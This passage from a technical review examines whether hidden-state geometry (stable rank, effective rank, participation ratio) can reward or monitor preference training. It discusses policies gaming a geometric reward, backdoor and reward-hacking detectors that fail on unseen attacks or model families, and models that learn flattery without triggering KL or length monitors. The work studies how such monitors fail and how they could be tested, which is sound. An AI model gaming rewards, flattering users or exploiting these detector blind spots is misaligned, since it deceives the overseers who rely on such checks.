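| Energy loss | Policy | The states entering and leaving the last layer |
| GeoAlign score | Policy, through a learned mapping | Differences between answers to one prompt, with the batch average |
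| Stable rank in SR-GRPO | Frozen starting model | Tokens within one answer |

Tang and Yang first tested whether stable rank agrees with preferences on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer had the higher stable rank in 84.0% of pairs with Qwen3-8B's hidden states, and in 67% to 76% with those of four other models. Qwen3-8B picked the better answer in 83.7% of pairs when asked to grade each answer from 1 to 5. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, stable rank reached 76.0%, ten points above the best alternative.

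Using stable rank to choose among 16 sampled answers also improved accuracy on science and mathematics questions. The abstract reports an average gain of 11.3 percentage points, but the plots show relative gains. The largest is 20.5%, for Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy rose by about 4.5 points to 26.5%.

They then used stable rank as the only reward in GRPO. The abstract's gains of 10% in science and 19% in mathematics match a comparison with a model trained on a learned reward. Training with stable rank raised the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 33.3% to 34.5% in science and from 28.0% to 32.4% in mathematics. More than half of the mathematics gain came from AIME 2025, a 30-problem test on which the model went from one correct answer to four.

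For a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the mathematics average rose from 58.5% to 64.7%. Rewarding answers to which the model assigned high probability raised it to 63.8%, so most of this gain didn't require stable rank.

### When the diagnostic becomes the target

A statistic that tracks quality in ordinary answers may stop doing so once a model is trained to increase it. Tang and Yang calculate stable rank with a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own hidden states. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether the policy's own representations gained or lost rank.

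The policy could still find text that has a high stable rank without being good. Tang and Yang report that stable rank favours concise answers without repetition, so it may partly be a repetition detector. An answer with ten tokens whose hidden states are perpendicular and equally long has a stable rank of 10. If the model then repeats the last token ten more times and its hidden state stays the same, stable rank drops to $20/11 \approx 1.8$. Repeating the whole answer with the same hidden states would leave it at 10, so stable rank can also miss repetition.

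Length also matters, because an answer of three tokens can't have a stable rank above 3. Using only the first 512 tokens gave almost the same accuracy, so differences in length beyond that point can't explain much of the result, but length could still affect the result for shorter answers. One could check for effects of length and repetition by testing stable rank on pairs matched on both, or by comparing it with a rule that always chooses the less repetitive answer.

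A list of unrelated words might score well too, if its hidden states point in many directions. Choosing the best of 16 answers would seldom reveal this problem, because it changes the distribution of answers by at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$ nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can change the distribution much more. Tang and Yang's runs included a KL penalty and ended with better benchmark scores, so moderate optimization can help. Training for longer with a weaker penalty would show whether accuracy starts to fall while stable rank keeps rising.

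The same problem affects the InfoRM measures. In the 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues penalize outliers directly by subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. MOP then stays low, but the penalty trains for this, and a policy might learn to write bad answers that InfoRM places near the SFT cloud. Their comparisons of the answers themselves are better evidence. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 8B model trained with the penalty in 43.6% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 17.9%.

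## How reliable the measurements are across models

A geometric statistic is useful as a diagnostic only if the same value means the same thing in different models. Often it does not, even in ordinary pretraining. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 small models to test whether effective rank predicts performance, and concluded that effective rank mainly reflects the training settings.

### Effective rank and loss in 108 models

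The models follow the OLMo design and come in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. For each size, Kulkarni and colleagues varied the batch size (how much text goes into each update), the weight decay (which keeps weights small), the learning rate, its final value, and the amount of training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens.

Models with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix tended to have a lower loss, but the relationship was loose. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. The table shows rank correlations with the loss on text like the training data. The middle column uses linear regression to remove the effects of model size and amount of text, and the last column controls for all training settings.

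| Statistic | Raw | Size and text removed | All settings controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Mean cosine, unembedding matrix | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Effective rank, last-layer hidden states | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Mean cosine, last-layer hidden states | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

The raw correlation of 0.77 between hidden-state rank and loss disappears after controlling for model size and text. It probably arises because the smallest models use a larger share of their few dimensions and also have the highest loss.

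Kulkarni and colleagues also subtracted the loss that a scaling law predicts from model size and the amount of training text. The correlations for effective rank stayed at −0.72 and 0.73, which they take as a sign that geometry explains something beyond those two quantities. But a linear correction for the same two quantities brought the hidden-state correlation to −0.01, so subtracting the scaling law's prediction probably failed to remove the effect of size.

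Training settings had a clearer effect on the unembedding matrix's effective rank than on the loss. As batch size grew, the rank rose, while the loss first fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay raised the rank whether or not the loss improved. Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of near zero, raised both the rank and the loss. Models trained on more text had a higher rank and a lower loss, but they were also trained with larger batches, so the extra text may not be what raised their rank.

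The suite may be less varied than the number 108 suggests. According to the published table of settings, each size has 18 variants, but the same baseline configuration appears in all five groups of experiments, so there are only 14 distinct configurations per size. If the researchers trained the baseline five times with different seeds, those runs could show how much effective rank varies by chance, but the paper doesn't report that variation.

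### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Kulkarni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Python code or on web pages about mathematics. Neither effective rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted how well a model learned the new material. The effective rank of the hidden states was the best predictor. Adding it to a prediction from model size, compute and text explained another 7% of the variance in loss on code and 3% on mathematics.

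Forgetting was measured by testing the fine-tuned models on the original kind of text. On that text, the hidden states' effective rank added at most 0.3%. With training settings controlled, the correlation between mean cosine similarity and the loss was 0.27 after fine-tuning on code and −0.27 after fine-tuning on mathematics, so a developer who had calibrated a monitor on one dataset would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the other.

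Effective rank was more informative in one test, which showed that a very low rank can indicate a weakness that does not show up in the loss. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss despite a very low rank in the unembedding matrix, but they got much worse when the researchers compressed their weights to fewer bits.

### Pythia-14M and OLMo-14M

Small Pythia models get worse at predicting text late in pretraining, and earlier researchers attributed this to the low effective rank of the models' unembedding matrices. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that each layer ran its attention and feed-forward steps in sequence rather than in parallel.

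Pythia-14M's loss rose towards the end of training, just as its effective rank dropped sharply. OLMo-14M showed neither change. In a later run on less text with small batches, OLMo-14M's rank gradually fell to a much lower level, but its loss did not rise.

They conclude that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for the late decline. The comparison shows only that it is not sufficient, because it includes no model that declined while its rank stayed high. They also suggest that how fast rank falls may matter more than its level. Researchers could check this in preference training by measuring rank at frequent checkpoints, though one abrupt drop in one Pythia model is weak evidence.

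### How far this applies to preference training

The largest of these models has about 1% as many parameters as the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in most studies of preference training, so the weak correlations may not persist at that scale. With training settings controlled, the correlation between the unembedding matrix's effective rank and the loss was about zero in the 4-million-parameter models but −0.48 in the 75-million-parameter ones. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from 18 models per size.

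Most of their results also concern weights rather than hidden states, and they did no preference fine-tuning. They compared forgetting with a model's geometry before fine-tuning, so they did not test whether a change in rank during fine-tuning indicates damage.

Kulkarni and colleagues' findings about training settings are still relevant because SFT and DPO stages often use different batch sizes and learning rates, and either could produce a geometric difference that looks like an effect of preferences. They recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched settings, and they advise against stopping a run just because effective rank is falling.

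### How small samples lower the participation ratio

Participation ratio comes out too low when it is calculated from too few texts. Suppose the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are independent, and each has $d$ uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The true participation ratio is $d$. The covariance matrix estimated from the sample is $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top$, and its participation ratio is $(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2/\mathrm{tr}\,S^2$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The numerator is about $d^2$. The denominator is

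$$\mathrm{tr}\,S^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(h_i\cdot h_j)^2$$

In $n$ of these terms, a text is paired with itself, and each such term is about $d^2$. The other $n(n-1)$ terms average $d$. The denominator is therefore about $d^2/n + d$ instead of $d$, which gives

$$\text{participation ratio} \approx \frac{d^2}{d^2/n + d} = \frac{nd}{n+d}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, the result is about 804 for 1,000 texts and 2,906 for 10,000, although the points are spread equally across all 4,096 directions. Effective rank calculated from eigenvalues would be about 885 and 3,337, respectively.

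*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general rule. If all of a model's coordinates are recorded, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\text{true ratio}}$$

The bias is small when variance is concentrated in a few directions. A true ratio of 48, as in the earlier power-law example, comes out as 46 with 1,000 texts. But if training doubles a true ratio from 1,000 to 2,000, the measured ratio rises only from 500 to 667 with the same number of texts. In a batch of 64, the size Das and colleagues used for *SPINAL*, true ratios of 500 and 1,000 would come out as 57 and 60. Small samples can hide most of a real effect, or create a false one if researchers use different numbers of texts for the two checkpoints. Recording more tokens from the same texts helps less than the token count suggests, because neighbouring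 tokens are not independent.

The same paper corrects the bias by leaving out the terms that pair a text with itself. In a test on Llama 3, the corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. The ordinary estimate was much too low with about 48 sentences per language, although it still showed roughly how dimensionality rises and falls across layers. The method can't be applied directly to effective rank, which uses a logarithm that can't be split into such pairs.

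Noise in the hidden states has the opposite effect, and the amount of noise can differ between models. *Through the Looking Glass* represents each token by its average over several contexts, which leaves more noise in better models because their representations depend more on context. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves, averages each half separately, and calculates the covariance between the two sets of averages, so that independent noise cancels.

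Researchers can check whether a sample is large enough by splitting it in half and comparing the results. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) did this for the covariance of gradients in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With 200 texts, the 128 leading directions differed so much between halves that the rank estimates described only that sample.

### Token position, chat template and precision

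The first token can dominate an average over tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that almost any two words, even random ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 when the average included this token, and that leaving it out solved the problem.

Centering doesn't always remove the first token's effect, because that effect varies with text length. In a left-to-right model, the first token's hidden state depends on no other token, so it is the same vector $b$ in every text that starts with the same marker. It adds $b/T$ to the average hidden state of a text with $T$ tokens. If $b$ has norm 1,000, it shifts the average by 100 in a text of 10 tokens and by 50 in a text of 20. The leading direction of the spectrum may then mostly reflect text length.

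A chat template surrounds each prompt with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, so the last token is usually a marker that opens the answer and is the same for every prompt. Without a template, the last token is the prompt's final word or punctuation mark. Preference training might change the hidden states at one of these positions much more than at the other. A base model has usually had little training on the markers, so comparing it with a chat model on templated prompts also measures the difference in their training on the format.

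Jeong shows how much such choices can matter together. In a further experiment with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong compared versions of a procedure that differed in eight respects, including token position, layer, template and centering. The emotion distances they produced had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.03. Since several choices varied at once, the low correlation can't be attributed to any one of them. With one fixed procedure, the base and chat models in five of Jeong's six families had correlations of about 0.92 or higher.

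Jeong also compared 16-bit with 8-bit weights, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. The correlation between the two versions was 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. But the procedure recorded hidden states halfway through stories that the models wrote themselves. Once the two versions chose different words, they were processing different texts, so these correlations may overstate how much rounding changed the representations. Giving both versions the same fixed texts would avoid this problem.

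### Layer, centering and corpus

The best layer depends partly on how hidden states are extracted. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), the extraction method determined which layers best matched behaviour in word-association tasks across eight instruction-tuned models. Searching for the best layer can also produce false positives. Testing four statistics at each of 32 layers gives 128 comparisons, about six of which would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so these false positives could occur together and look like a consistent pattern.

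Centering should be the same for every checkpoint, and reporting results with and without it is a useful check. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for the variety of metaphors, and their result had the same direction either way. Outlier coordinates need a similar check. *All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. When comparing two checkpoints, both should be standardized with the starting checkpoint's means and standard deviations, because standardizing each one separately would erase any change in how much a coordinate varies.

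Papers can use the same name for different calculations. Rudman and colleagues tested isotropy measures for six properties, such as staying the same when the mean shifts. IsoScore had all six and mean cosine similarity had only one, though the researchers chose the properties. The appendix by Kulkarni and colleagues describes IsoScore with a different formula, equivalent to the logarithm of effective rank divided by the logarithm of the width. For 4,096 eigenvalues that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, that formula gives 0.73, while the original gives 0.01.

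Measurements also depend on the text used to make them. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) scores how closely the distances between hidden states resemble distances along the branches of a tree, with lower scores meaning a closer resemblance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.62 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.69 on programming problems. Differences between model families were larger, with a median of 0.43 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using both general text and prompts like those in the preference data would show whether an effect extends beyond the kind of text used in fine-tuning.

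### Detectors outside the conditions they were built for

No published study seems to report error rates for a geometric detector of preference tuning on model families that weren't used to build it. Results from related detectors suggest that doing well on such families could be hard.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built a classifier to distinguish healthy from damaged LoRA updates to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using their spectra. The healthy updates came from SFT on preferred answers, and the damaged ones came from DPO with reversed labels, which trained the model to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. The classifier correctly labeled all 11 held-out updates, but it could have done so by distinguishing SFT from DPO rather than by detecting damage.

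Paul then tested a classifier, trained on the DPO updates, on updates constructed from steering vectors. It scored every steering update as healthier than every DPO update, although the models with the steering updates could no longer write coherent text. Simple summaries of the spectrum were also misleading. In a pilot with seven updates, the effective rank and stable rank after 600 steps of DPO were within 4% of the healthy average, even though the model's behaviour had changed the most. The classifier could still detect the change from layer-by-layer patterns.

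*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used similar features to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a specific trigger. The detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random example with a backdoor higher than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was at least 0.998 when the detector was trained and tested on the same type of attack, but it fell as low as 0.60 on types of attack it had not been trained on.

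A spectrum may also contain little relevant information. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) used the effective rank of the gradients to distinguish good training data from corrupted data in three models. The scores were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports how well a monitor detected reward hacking in three model families. For models trained only on reward-hacking examples, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96 for Llama, 0.90 for Falcon and 0.78 for Qwen. These results don't show how a monitor would perform on a fourth family. The method looks for signs of hacking in the activations and doesn't rely on a general measure of their shape.

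Statistics of a model's text can be just as hard to interpret. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 and other small models repeatedly on their own output and measured the entropy of their text in several ways. Across the settings tested, neither a rise nor a fall in any one of these entropies reliably indicated that a model had become worse at predicting real text.

The same experiments show how similar statistics can disagree. Srivastava calculated three entropies from word frequencies, using formulas that, when applied to a spectrum, give the logarithms of stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank. Each entropy fell when GPT-2 was trained at lower sampling temperatures and rose at higher ones. The switch came at 0.927 for the counterpart of stable rank, 0.962 for participation ratio and 0.997 for effective rank, while the number of different words began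 to rise only at 1.035. Models trained at a temperature of 1 therefore used fewer different words but used them more evenly. Fine-tuning on human text could produce the same pattern while the model improved, so the pattern alone did not indicate damage.

### A sound test

Paul's experiment shows why a test needs both healthy and failed runs of each kind of training. The four groups below would all start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of steps, batch size and learning rate, except where a setting is changed to cause a failure.

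| | Preference training | Further SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs | DPO or PPO with standard settings | Preferred answers only |
| Failed runs | Weak KL penalty, excessive learning rate or mislabelled pairs | Excessive learning rate or low-quality answers |

A difference between the two healthy groups would suggest that the change is specific to preference training, though the reversed-label control is still needed to separate the effect of the preferences from that of the loss. If healthy and failed runs also differ, the statistic could help identify failed runs. Researchers should use behavioural tests to decide which runs failed before they look at the geometry.

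Several seeds per group are essential. Suppose effective rank rises by an average of 30 over five DPO runs and 22 over five SFT runs, with a standard deviation of 6 in each group. The difference of 8 has a standard error of $6\sqrt{2/5} \approx 3.8$, so it falls just short of significance at the 5% level. With only one run per method, it would be impossible to distinguish such a difference from chance.

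Researchers would test the statistic on unseen model families by choosing the statistic, layer, texts and threshold using some families, then applying them unchanged to others. The threshold should apply to the change from each run's starting checkpoint, because absolute values differ too much between families. Even these changes may not be comparable between families. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the values and trends of common measures, such as weight and gradient norms, depend on the architecture and the type of failure.

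The results should include missed failures and false alarms as well as AUROC, and estimating these error rates takes many runs. A detector that raises no false alarms in 10 healthy runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 healthy runs without a false alarm, or more if runs within a family resemble one another. False alarms matter because most runs are probably healthy. If 5% of runs fail and a detector catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of healthy runs, only about a third of the runs it flags would be failures.

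The geometric statistic should also improve on predictions from KL divergence, answer length and output entropy. The simplest way to check is to fit one predictor with these three measures and another that adds the geometric statistic, then test both on the withheld families. *Rift* (2026) shows why answer length should be included. Its deception detector transferred between model families, but when the researchers matched the texts for length, the result held for only two of the three families.

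The failed runs should include cases that simpler measures are likely to miss, since geometric measures would be most valuable if they detected those. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can start flattering users without moving far in KL divergence, and that monitors for length or formatting catch only the tricks they were designed for.

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* is a good example of how to take these measurements. It calculates effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank on a fixed set of hidden states, and also records the entropy of the predictions and how often the top prediction matches the starting model's. The same forward passes produce all of these, so the output measures take very little extra computation.
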